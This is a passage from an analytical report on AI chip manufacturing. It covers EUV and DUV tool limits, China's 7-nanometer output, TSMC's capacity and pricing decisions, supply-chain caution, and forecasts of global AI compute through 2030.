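Patel's firm sells estimates like these, so it benefits when people worry about shortages. Outsiders cannot check its full model, but Patel gave the main inputs to the EUV estimate in public, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### Could older fabs make AI chips instead?

Chipmakers can make AI processors without EUV. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on a 7-nanometer process that used only DUV. A DUV tool can't print lines that fine in a single exposure, so the fab uses multi-patterning, which splits a dense layer into two or more coarser patterns and prints them one after another. Each additional pattern takes more tool time and adds another chance of misalignment.

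Dwarkesh Patel put this objection to Dylan Patel. He guessed that the world had about as much 7-nanometer capacity as N3 capacity, around 150,000 wafers a month, and suggested that using the 7-nanometer capacity could add 50 or 100 gigawatts. He said that Nvidia's chips had improved only about threefold with 16-bit numbers from the A100 to Blackwell, and that part of the gain came from better design. Based on the specifications given earlier, the gain was fourfold for each die, or eightfold for the whole GPU.

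A new 7-nanometer chip could do better than an A100. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, and each of Rubin's two dies has 168 billion. A new die with as many transistors as the A100 and the same output per transistor as Rubin would do about 650 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice as many as the A100 and a third as many as a Rubin die. On that assumption, 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers would equal about 48,000 at N3, or a little under 30 percent of TSMC's N3 capacity in mid-2026. This estimate is optimistic because older transistors are slower and use more power. The extra power would also make the added capacity look larger in gigawatts than in useful computing.

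Dylan Patel replied that newer chips outperform older ones by more than the difference in arithmetic speed. He cited the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell in serving some large models quickly. Those models use mainly 8-bit numbers, so Blackwell's 4-bit mode does not explain the gap.

That is a good argument against making more A100s, but a weaker one against using the fabs that made them. Since Hopper and Blackwell share a process family, most of the gap must come from links, memory and system design. Engineers could use many of the same improvements in a new 7-nanometer chip. But they could not fit as many transistors on each die, and a system with three times as many dies has to move more data between them. Patel accepted that some improvements would carry over, and that chipmakers might turn to 7 nanometers if AI compute became valuable enough.

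A system with 7-nanometer processors and the same memory would still need about 1.4 EUV tools per gigawatt, because memory accounts for about 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV exposures per gigawatt in the breakdown above. The supply of new DUV tools is limited too. ASML expected to be able to make about 130 immersion tools, its most advanced DUV type, in 2026, and N3 fabs also need them for many of the layers that don't use EUV.

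### China's 7-nanometer production

China is the best real-world test of this idea, because export controls prevent ASML from selling EUV tools there. SMIC, the country's largest foundry, uses DUV tools to make 7-nanometer chips, including the Ascend AI processors that Huawei designs. Dylan Patel says all of China's 7- and 14-nanometer capacity uses DUV tools from ASML.

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, and the best-known figures date from 2025. That February, the Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield on its latest Ascend chips had reached nearly 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each. For a die of that size, the simple yield formula gives 51 percent at 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the density assumed earlier for TSMC. SMIC could therefore still produce large chips with multi-patterning, though its yield was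 lower than this estimate for TSMC and its cost per wafer was probably higher.

Volume was a bigger problem. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. SemiAnalysis lists the 910C at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 390 trillion per die. At that rate, 1.6 million dies would equal about 620,000 H100s. The 72,000 Rubin GPUs that Nvidia ships each month equal about 290,000 H100s by the same measure, so Rubin shipments alone would match Huawei's planned output for the year in a little over two months. Huawei's plan may have included dies that TSMC had made earlier for an intermediary, in which case SMIC's share of the total was smaller.

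At 40 percent yield, a wafer gives about 31 good dies, so 1.6 million dies a year would take only about 4,300 wafers a month. The low output therefore does not show how many AI chips a country could make without EUV if its other inputs were plentiful. In 2025 SemiAnalysis concluded that HBM had become Huawei's main bottleneck, after export controls cut off most foreign supplies. SMIC must also divide its 7-nanometer wafers between AI processors and Huawei's phone chips.

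Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system makes up for weaker chips by linking 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables. According to SemiAnalysis, it does about 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, but it uses nearly four times as much power and more than five times as many processors. A buyer with cheap electricity and no access to Nvidia's chips might accept that trade-off. The system is a poor choice for anyone who can get N3 wafers, and it uses more HBM, which is also scarce.

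ASML (2025) expected its Chinese business to fall significantly in 2026 after two very strong years. China could expand DUV production faster if it made its own tools, and Patel thinks it will be able to make DUV tools entirely by itself by 2030. He estimated that it would make around 100 a year, but called this "a shot in the dark". ASML already makes hundreds a year. Patel also expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030, but not many.

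Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s, but its customers did not reach high-volume production until about 2020.

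## Why do chipmakers not build faster?

Chipmakers build cautiously because they receive only a small share of the revenue from AI chips but could lose billions of dollars on a fab without orders. They also must judge demand years ahead, largely from what customers tell them. Customers who sign binding orders early get more chips, and TSMC has spent more as it has become more confident about demand.

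### Who earns the money from a gigawatt

Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, asks why the industry leaves so much money unearned. He estimates that $6 billion of fab spending produces a gigawatt of AI chips every year. Tools account for $3 to $4 billion of that, a figure he got by having a language model run SemiAnalysis's equipment model. He says each gigawatt earns about $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first year's chips earn money for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, which adds up to 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion in revenue. Even after he halves that to account for other companies' costs, each dollar of fab spending brings in more than $100 of revenue by his calculation.

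His $100 billion is high for 2026. In the same interview, Dylan Patel said that AI companies earn $30 to $40 billion a year from each gigawatt that serves customers, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 billion. But they use only about 40 percent of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. They pay $10 to $15 billion a year to rent each gigawatt, which covers the chips, the building, power, operation and the cloud company's profit. The table uses a rent of $13 billion, and its amounts are in billions of dollars.

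| Yearly revenue per gigawatt serving customers | Yearly revenue per gigawatt overall | Left after rent | Left over five years (15 gigawatt-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 405 |
| 50 | 20 | 7 | 105 |
| 35 | 14 | 1 | 15 |

AI companies must still pay salaries and other costs from what is left. The lower rows are more realistic for 2026, since Anthropic first made a profit in the second quarter. Even in the last row, the remainder is 2.5 times the $6 billion spent on fabs, so including the missing costs narrows Dwarkesh Patel's gap but does not close it.

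Very little of this money reaches the foundry. At the wafer prices given earlier, TSMC gets about $1.2 billion, not counting packaging, for the 55,000 N3 and 6,000 N5 wafers in a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems. The capacity to make that many wafers a year costs about $2 billion at IBS's prices, and most of the rest of the $6 billion presumably pays for memory fabs. An AI company earns money from a chip for years, but TSMC sells each wafer only once. On these figures, TSMC gets about $3 of revenue over five years for each dollar it invests in fabs.

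Building fab capacity is still good business. At TSMC's operating margin of 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a $2 billion investment would earn about $0.7 billion a year as long as the fab stayed full.

TSMC could charge AI companies much more. A fivefold increase in its prices would add only about $4.8 billion, or 10 percent, to the cost of a $50 billion data center. Chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that customers could not survive a four- or fivefold increase, according to TSMC's transcript, and that may be true of phone makers. Keeping prices lower helps TSMC keep customers' trust, but it also gives the company less reason to build capacity for them.

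### Gluts and idle fabs

Most of a fab's costs do not fall when orders do. The $20 billion fab described earlier makes up to 50,000 N3 wafers a month. If its owner spreads the cost of the $15 billion of equipment over five years and the $5 billion building over ten, depreciation is $3.5 billion a year, however many wafers the fab makes.

| Capacity in use | Wafers a year | Depreciation per wafer |
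|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600,000 | $5,800 |
| 50% | 300,000 | $11,700 |
| 25% | 150,000 | $23,300 |

A half-empty fab would still cover its depreciation at $20,000 a wafer. But a glut also lowers prices, and at $14,000 a wafer the same fab would have only $2,300 per wafer left after depreciation to pay for staff, materials, maintenance and research.

New nodes also take years to become as profitable as old ones. TSMC expected the gross margin of its N3 node to reach the company average during 2026, more than three years after production began (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

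Memory makers went through a bad glut more recently than other chipmakers. In 2023 SK Hynix lost about 7.7 trillion won ($6 billion), and Samsung's chip division lost nearly twice as much. According to Dylan Patel, memory makers responded by not building new fabs, so they had nowhere to put more tools when AI demand rose.

TSMC's last boom also ended in a downturn, though the company stayed very profitable. In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, it planned to spend $100 billion over three years. Then sales of phones and PCs fell, and TSMC's revenue dropped by about 9 percent in 2023. It gave up plans for a 7-nanometer fab in Kaohsiung and used the site for N2 instead.

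Relying on a few large customers adds to the risk. When an analyst pointed out in July 2026 that TSMC depended more than ever on its five largest customers, Wei replied, "that's not our concern", adding that many new companies were entering the AI industry. However, many of TSMC's customers ultimately depend on the same two buyers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dylan Patel estimates that these two will take about 30 percent of the AI compute added in 2026 and 40 to 50 percent in 2027. If regulation or safety concerns stopped them from releasing their best models, orders could fall at several chip designers at once.

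Patel says suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because they thought it could not pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion.

### TSMC's spending and revenue

TSMC's revenue has grown faster than its capital spending since 2022, but almost all of the gap had appeared by 2024. The table gives figures from the company's accounts in billions of dollars. The 2026 row uses its growth forecast and the midpoint of its spending range.

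| Year | Revenue | Capital spending | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75.9 | 36.3 | 48% |
| 2023 | 69.3 | 30.4 | 44% |
| 2024 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 33% |
| 2025 | 122.4 | 40.9 | 33% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 176 | 62 | 35% |

From 2022 to 2026, revenue grows 2.3 times and capital spending 1.7 times. From 2024 to 2026, both roughly double.

Spending has grown faster than capacity. TSMC says that a unit of N2 capacity costs substantially more than a unit of N3 capacity, and Wei cited more expensive tools as one reason for raising the 2026 budget. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박지은, 2026). Higher prices and a shift to advanced nodes therefore account for much of the revenue growth.

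In January 2026 an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether AI demand was real. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei said, adding that careless investment would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances.

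By July he was more confident and had raised the year's budget, but he still discounted what customers told him. He said he believed each of them was being truthful, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If several companies each plan to win most of the same market, their combined orders will be too large. TSMC also checks whether data centers have buildings and racks ready, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent a team to the United States to inspect power supplies and construction.

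The checks have not made TSMC's forecasts accurate. It first expected revenue to grow by close to 30 percent in 2026, then raised the forecast to slightly more than 40 percent and finally to 44 percent. When it made the last increase in October, it left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A company can do little to speed up construction in the last weeks of a year, so the unchanged budget does not necessarily mean TSMC was holding back. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept asking for more.

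TSMC benefits from erring toward too little capacity. High use of its fabs supports its profits, and its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, credited that high use to "our disciplined approach to capacity planning."

### From AI company to mirror maker

Demand for AI chips passes through several companies before it reaches the suppliers that take longest to expand. Dylan Patel says that if OpenAI and Anthropic need X, Nvidia builds "X - 1", and each company further down the chain cuts the figure again, sometimes by half.

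Small cuts to planned growth compound along the supply chain. Suppose AI companies want chip supply to grow by 100 percent, and each supplier plans for four-fifths of the growth its customer wants. The chip designer plans for 80 percent, the foundry for 64 percent, the toolmaker for 51 percent and the mirror maker for 41 percent.

Toolmakers have good reason to be careful, because their sales depend on how fast fabs are growing. A foundry with 100 tools that expands by 20 percent buys 20 more. If it expands by 10 percent the next year, it buys 12, so the toolmaker's sales fall by 40 percent even though the foundry is still growing.

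Demand signals also reach chipmakers slowly. SemiAnalysis argued in 2024 that reasoning models would need much more memory, because they work through long texts and must store the results of earlier calculations. Patel says memory prices took about a year to reflect this. Memory makers then took three to six months to start building fabs, which take another two years. The first significant output therefore comes more than three years after the first warning.

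Higher prices would speed up expansion. Memory makers began building within months of a sharp rise in prices, but TSMC has raised prices slowly, and Patel says ASML has never raised them by more than its tools improved. He suggests an investor could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV tools in two years, then sell that right to a chipmaker. Speculators have done something similar with gas turbines for data centers. He doubts ASML would agree, but the offer might still persuade the company that demand is real.

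AI companies could pay suppliers to expand, but Dylan Patel says they don't have enough cash yet. He expects their revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, compared with about $2 trillion of capital spending on AI. That explains why they can't finance the whole supply chain, but not why nobody funds its bottlenecks. Chipmakers funded one in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to ASML's research, mainly on EUV, and bought 23 percent of its shares.

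### Orders that suppliers can rely on

A customer loses no money if its forecast is wrong, so suppliers trust binding orders more. TSMC's customers can sign orders that they cannot cancel or return, and they sometimes pay deposits. According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia secured most of its N3 supply by committing earlier than Google and Amazon. Nvidia had also arranged supplies of circuit boards and memory, so it was more likely to be able to use the wafers.

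Google acted later. Patel says Google's orders for TPUs rose several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, so suddenly that it had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which had agreed to buy a million of the chips. When Google's own AI products became popular and it asked for more, TSMC had almost no capacity left for 2026. Patel calls this a "narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and data centers, so the motives he gives are less certain than the order of events. Delays to some of Google's and Amazon's chips also contributed.

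Similar commitments connect the other companies in the chain. The cloud company CoreWeave has more than 98 percent of its capacity on contracts that average more than three years. Smaller cloud companies typically sign a customer first, then use the contract to borrow money for construction. In early 2026 Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

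Even a three-year contract may end before a new fab reaches full output, if the chipmaker starts building on the day the customer signs. The chipmaker must then sell most of the fab's output without guaranteed buyers. Such contracts therefore work better for dividing up existing capacity than for funding new fabs, unless deliveries start later or the customer pays part of the construction cost up front.

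### Epoch AI's argument about lead times

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of AI compute would slow as projects became larger. Investors don't know what AI will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to fund an expansion of about tenfold at a time and check the returns before funding the next. Larger expansions take longer, so investors wait longer to see the returns.

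The table gives Epoch's estimates of how long each kind of investment takes.

| What an AI company needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
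| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, the total would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch expected accumulated delays to push that to about 2035.

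Epoch was more certain of the effect's direction than its size, and thought lead times might grow by as little as four months per tenfold step. Lead times could shrink if governments made AI a priority or robots sped up construction. Better tests of what AI can do might also let investors judge the returns before a project is finished.

The slowdown had not reached OpenAI by 2026. Dylan Patel's figures show its compute growing from 0.6 to 2 gigawatts in 2025 and to more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Part of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's supply, and that share cannot keep rising indefinitely. Cloud companies have also avoided some of the delay by overlapping the steps, as Google did with its early deposits on turbines.

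TSMC behaves more as Epoch predicted. It raises its budget after each round of checks, and most of the new capacity arrives years later. In January, Wei said the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

### Is TSMC too cautious?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued in January 2026 that TSMC was limiting the growth of AI. TSMC cut its capital spending in 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies responded to ChatGPT by spending much more. Thompson blames those cuts for the present chip shortage. He calls TSMC's caution "extremely rational", but says it moves the risk to cloud companies, which lose revenue when they cannot get enough chips.

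The possible loss is much larger for the cloud companies. The $20 billion fab in the earlier example makes enough N3 chips for about 11 gigawatts a year. If TSMC doesn't build it, TSMC loses about $12 billion in yearly sales, while the cloud companies lose about $143 billion in yearly rent on each year's chips, at $13 billion a gigawatt.

But they would also have to spend about $550 billion on data centers to use one year of the fab's output. If demand then collapsed, they would lose far more than TSMC. TSMC's caution limits those losses, but it also reduces their revenue if AI succeeds.

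Thompson's criticism also benefits from hindsight. In mid-2023 TSMC said that AI server processors brought in only about 6 percent of its revenue, and its total sales were falling. More spending then would have eased the shortage of 2026, but TSMC would have had to bet on a small part of its business during a slump.

The opposite view is that scarce wafers protect the industry from a bubble. Thompson partly accepts this, since he thinks a true AI bubble would require competition among foundries. Rents for older chips support the argument. According to Dylan Patel, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. He calculates that if companies could buy unlimited numbers of newer chips, it would rent for only about $1.00 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 once Rubin was plentiful. Because newer chips are scarce, some AI companies have instead agreed to pay up to $2.40, which has saved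 H100 owners from a loss.

Scarce wafers make a glut of chips less likely, but they don't prevent a financial bubble, because a shortage limits how many chips companies can buy, not how much they pay for them. SpaceX has rented compute to Anthropic and Google at $25 to $40 billion a gigawatt, two or three times the usual rate. If AI revenue disappoints, buyers who paid shortage prices could lose more on each chip than they would have in a well-supplied market.

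Thompson proposes that cloud companies and chip designers help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative to TSMC. But Wei says a customer that changes foundries needs two or three years to design a product for the new process and another one or two to increase production.

Cloud companies could also take on some of the chipmakers' risk by paying for fabs in advance. The example fab would cost $20 billion, less than 4 percent of what they would spend on data centers to use one year of its output. If they are as sure of future demand as they say, paying in advance would be a cheap way to insure against a chip shortage.

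The threat of competition may already be having some effect. According to 张, Wei said in July that TSMC considers its rivals whenever it plans capacity, and said in October that the company did not want to leave business to others.

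## How much AI compute could be produced by the early 2030s?

The most detailed forecasts put the world's AI data centers at 300 to 435 gigawatts in 2030, up from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. That would be at least 500 million H100 equivalents, compared with about 20 million at the end of 2025. Growth is already slower than it was in 2023, and most forecasters expect it to slow further. AI research could continue on companies' existing chips, but its speed would depend on how much researchers need larger experiments.

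### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run an AI company could carry out in 2030. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Epoch then checked whether communication delays or shortages of electricity, chips or data would prevent a run that large.

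To project chip production, Epoch started with packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging had been growing 30 to 100 percent a year, and TSMC planned to expand it by 60 percent a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow 60 percent a year, while an analyst firm expected output to grow 45 percent. Epoch therefore assumed that GPU production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. It expected output of advanced wafers to grow only 5 to 20 percent a year, with about a fifth of them going to data center GPUs.

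Its median estimate was that one company could devote 100 million H100 equivalents to a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. The run would take 9 × 10²⁹ operations. H100s working at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed could finish it in 130 days, or 11.25 million seconds:

100 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 11.25 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁹

The world total would be several times larger than 100 million H100 equivalents. Epoch assumed that one company would own 10 to 40 percent of all AI chips and use about 80 percent of its share for training. If the company owns 20 percent, the world has 100 million ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 625 million H100 equivalents. Epoch also estimated that the world's chips would perform 2 × 10³⁰ to 4 × 10³¹ operations a year. The geometric midpoint of that range is the yearly output of about 350 million H100s, again running at 40 percent of peak speed.

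The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that chip production is a significant constraint but, if investment continues, is unlikely to prevent the largest models from continuing to grow at current rates until 2030. It uses the same 10 to 40 percent range for one company's share of chips, so it probably relies partly on Epoch's work.

### How the forecast has held up

Almost every part of the chip supply has grown faster than Epoch expected or near the top of its range. The table compares Epoch's assumptions with the figures given earlier and the shipments in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

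| | Assumption in 2024 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100s shipped in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | 2.7 million, including H200s |
| Growth in CoWoS capacity | 30–100% a year | About 85% a year in 2025 and 2026 |
| Growth in HBM | 45–60% a year | 94% in 2025, by revenue |
| Growth in advanced wafers | 5–20% a year | About 50% in 2025 |
| AI's share of advanced wafers | About 20% through 2030 | About 10% in 2025, at least 26% in 2026 |

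AI's use of N3 wafers now resembles a scenario that Epoch considered plausible but left out of its main forecast, in which GPUs come to dominate TSMC's newest nodes. The 2026 wafer share uses a broader definition of AI chips, but the resemblance holds even after allowing for that.

The world's stock of AI compute would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2 each year from the end of 2025 to reach 350 to 625 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to late 2026, so the 2024 estimate of chip supply looks cautious.

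Epoch's estimate of the largest training run looks too high, because AI companies put much less of their compute into one run than Epoch assumed. Patel says Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months for pre-training, the longest stage of training, on its Mythos model. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo, so the run used at most 14 percent of its capacity. If a company in 2030 uses 14 percent of its chips for its largest run, instead of the 80 percent Epoch assumed, the run shrinks from 9 × 10²⁹ operations to about 1.6 × 10²⁹, which is still close to the fourfold-a-year trend.

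*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made a more pessimistic forecast, which proved less accurate. It treated chip manufacturing as one of the main obstacles to human-level AI. It estimated that Nvidia was making roughly 1 million A100 equivalents a year from about 20,000 wafers, and that an order for 10 million would take three to five years because TSMC would have to build new fabs. By the end of 2025, less than three years later, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 63 million A100s, using only a small share of the world's advanced wafers.

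### The limit from skilled labor

A shortage of trained people could limit chip production even if money and machines were plentiful. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, found that for this reason manufacturing is unlikely to provide a cumulative compute capacity of more than 10³⁶ operations by 2034. The paper concluded that this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but that chipmakers could still expand a great deal.

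The 10³⁶ limit is far above what current trends in chip production would allow. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit speed does about 6.3 × 10²² operations a year. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year from 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, the chips could do about 5 × 10³³ operations in total by the end of 2034, one two-hundredth of the limit. To reach 10³⁶ by then, the stock would have to grow almost fivefold every year for nine years.

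The finding is therefore evidence against scenarios in which AI or robots make chip production grow explosively within a decade, but it is consistent with ordinary industry forecasts. Labor shortages could still keep growth well below the limit, as those of mirror makers at Zeiss and fab workers in Arizona suggest.

### Forecasts in gigawatts

In August 2026 Patel forecast that companies would add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. He called 80 gigawatts an upper bound for additions in 2028. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, these additions would bring the total to 180 gigawatts at the end of 2028. In the interview he agreed that the total would be more than 200, so he probably assumes a higher starting figure.

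Patel's forecast depends on finance and politics as well as factories. His firm expects about $11 trillion of capital spending on AI from 2024 to 2029, with about $5 trillion of it borrowed. At $50 billion a gigawatt, adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost $5 trillion annually, not counting the power plants and buildings companies will need later. He expects higher interest rates, local bans on data centers and limits on releasing new models to keep construction below what AI revenue alone would justify.

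The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has lowered its forecast of AI's power use. In 2025 it forecast compute growth by multiplying expected growth in chip production (1.65 times a year) by growth in chip efficiency (1.35 times a year). AI 2027 had AI using 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, gives the project's earlier forecast as 435 gigawatts by 2030, and another version of it gives the new forecast as 300 gigawatts.

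Europe 2031 extends the 300-gigawatt figure by one year with a logistic curve, which flattens over time, and reaches 373 gigawatts in 2031. Annual growth falls from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by then, mainly because the supply of EUV tools is limited. The forecast checks this result against Patel's EUV estimate. The tools could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2031 if they made nothing else, or 390 to 430 if AI used half of their output.

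Enverus, an energy data company, has a much lower forecast. It expects AI chip production to reach 25 gigawatts a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35, which seems to be less than companies are already adding. Much of the gap arises because Enverus appears to count only the power drawn by the chips, not by the whole data center. Its figure for 2023 is 1.2 gigawatts, close to the 1.1 gigawatts that Epoch AI's data give for chips alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so Enverus's 25 gigawatts of chips would fill about 50 gigawatts of data centers, the amount Patel expects in 2027.

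The rest of the gap comes from AI's share of EUV capacity. Enverus expects AI to use about 30 percent of that capacity in 2030, up from 20 to 25 percent in 2025. Patel's 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029 would take about two-thirds of it, by the earlier EUV calculation.

The International Energy Agency is also cautious, projecting in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that electricity use by AI data centers will triple by 2030. It says shortages of chips and energy equipment make faster growth less likely. If capacity tripled too, it would reach about 90 gigawatts, which Patel expects the world to pass in 2027. But the agency sees a chance of faster growth after 2030, once suppliers have had time to expand.

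### The forecasts in a common unit

Converting gigawatts to H100 equivalents requires an assumption about the chips. The table shows several possible conversion rates, all for 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI's figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Basis | Calculation | H100 equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, with cooling and other equipment | 1 gigawatt ÷ 1,700 watts | 0.6 million |
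| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million ÷ 30 gigawatts | 0.7 million |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million ÷ 1.9 gigawatts | 0.9 million |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 × 1 gigawatt ÷ 2,800 watts | 0.9 million |
| Rubin | 8.75 × 350,000 GPUs | 3.1 million |

The Rubin row uses the earlier figures of 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt and 3.5 times Blackwell's 8-bit speed, which makes each Rubin equal to 8.75 H100s.

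The next table converts Patel's forecast from gigawatts to H100 equivalents in two ways. Both start from 20 million H100 equivalents and 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and both count capacity added in 2026 at 0.9 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt. In the slower case, each year's new chips do 28 percent more work per watt than the previous year's, the average gain Epoch AI found for 2010 to 2024. In the faster case, all capacity added from 2027 on is as efficient as Rubin. Patel gave no figure for 2030, so the table assumes 100 gigawatts. The last column continues the trend in Epoch's data, with additions growing 2.5 times a year from 13.3 million in 2025.

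| End of year | Patel, total gigawatts | Slower case, millions of H100 equivalents | Faster case, millions | Epoch's trend continued, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | 47 | 47 | 53 |
| 2027 | 110 | 105 | 200 | 140 |
| 2028 | 180 | 210 | 420 | 345 |
| 2029 | 275 | 390 | 710 | 870 |
| 2030 | 375 | 630 | 1,020 | 2,200 |

Patel's forecast and Epoch's trend agree fairly well through 2028. After that, continuing the trend would probably require more chips than the fabs could make. The trend implies adding about 520 million H100 equivalents in 2029, or 276 gigawatts of chips in the slower case and 168 in the faster one. By the earlier calculation, all the world's EUV tools could make about 146 to 173 gigawatts of chips that year. Growth must slow by about 2029 unless new chips are much more efficient than Rubin.

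Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated near-term compute growth from spending. The largest cloud companies were increasing capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and chips were becoming about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that each year adds about 2.2 times as much new compute as the year before (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch expected growth of two to three times a year, but it does not forecast that the trend will last until 2030.

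The final table compares the 2030 forecasts. It uses 1.7 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, the average for 2030 in the slower case.

| Forecast | Main basis | Gigawatts | Millions of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Growth in packaging and memory | 210–370 | 350–625 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Chip production and efficiency | 435 | 740 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Supply bottlenecks, mainly EUV | 300 | 510 |
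| Patel, extended to 2030 | Orders, supply chain and finance | 375 | 630 |

The forecasts agree more closely than the uncertainty justifies, and they are not fully independent, since several rely on the same data from SemiAnalysis and Epoch. Forecasts that agree on the amount of compute can also differ on how much power it will need. AI 2027 predicted 100 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027, almost the same as Patel's slower case, but estimated that they would need 60 gigawatts rather than 110.

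Measuring AI compute in gigawatts makes China's position look stronger than it is. According to Europe 2031, China has 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100 equivalents. H100 equivalents, however, don't count gains in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

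### What fab limits mean for AI progress

A better training method works on chips already installed, so a company can use it on all of them within days or weeks. A better chip takes about a year after tape-out to ship in volume, and a new fab takes several years. Carl Shulman made this argument in 2023, and it matters most if AI starts to do much of the research.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: improving software, designing better chips, and, together with robots, building more chips. Fab construction directly limits only the last. If AI could improve its own software quickly, most of the resulting progress might come in less time than it takes to build a fab and make its first wafer.

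Some economic models represent fab limits as a cost instead of a delay. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, adds an adjustment cost that rises when companies expand compute quickly, so investors can still expand at almost any speed if they pay enough. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that GATE does not explicitly model steps that must happen one after another, and questions its result that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. A model with fixed construction times would show slower initial growth, however much investors spent.

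### Could research continue on existing chips?

The largest AI companies could increase their research compute for several years even if the world's total grew slowly. Patel says about half of their compute goes to research and 10 percent to developing the final models. Moving the 40 percent that serves customers to research would raise research compute by a factor of 1.8, but it would end most of their revenue.

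OpenAI and Anthropic could also take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and their compute grows a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80 percent within five years. Like the reallocation of chip capacity from phone makers, this shift from other AI users can happen only once. Keeping up fourfold annual growth after that would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year.

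Dwarkesh Patel estimates that better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, about the time it takes to build a new fab, the same chips could do 81 times as much useful work.

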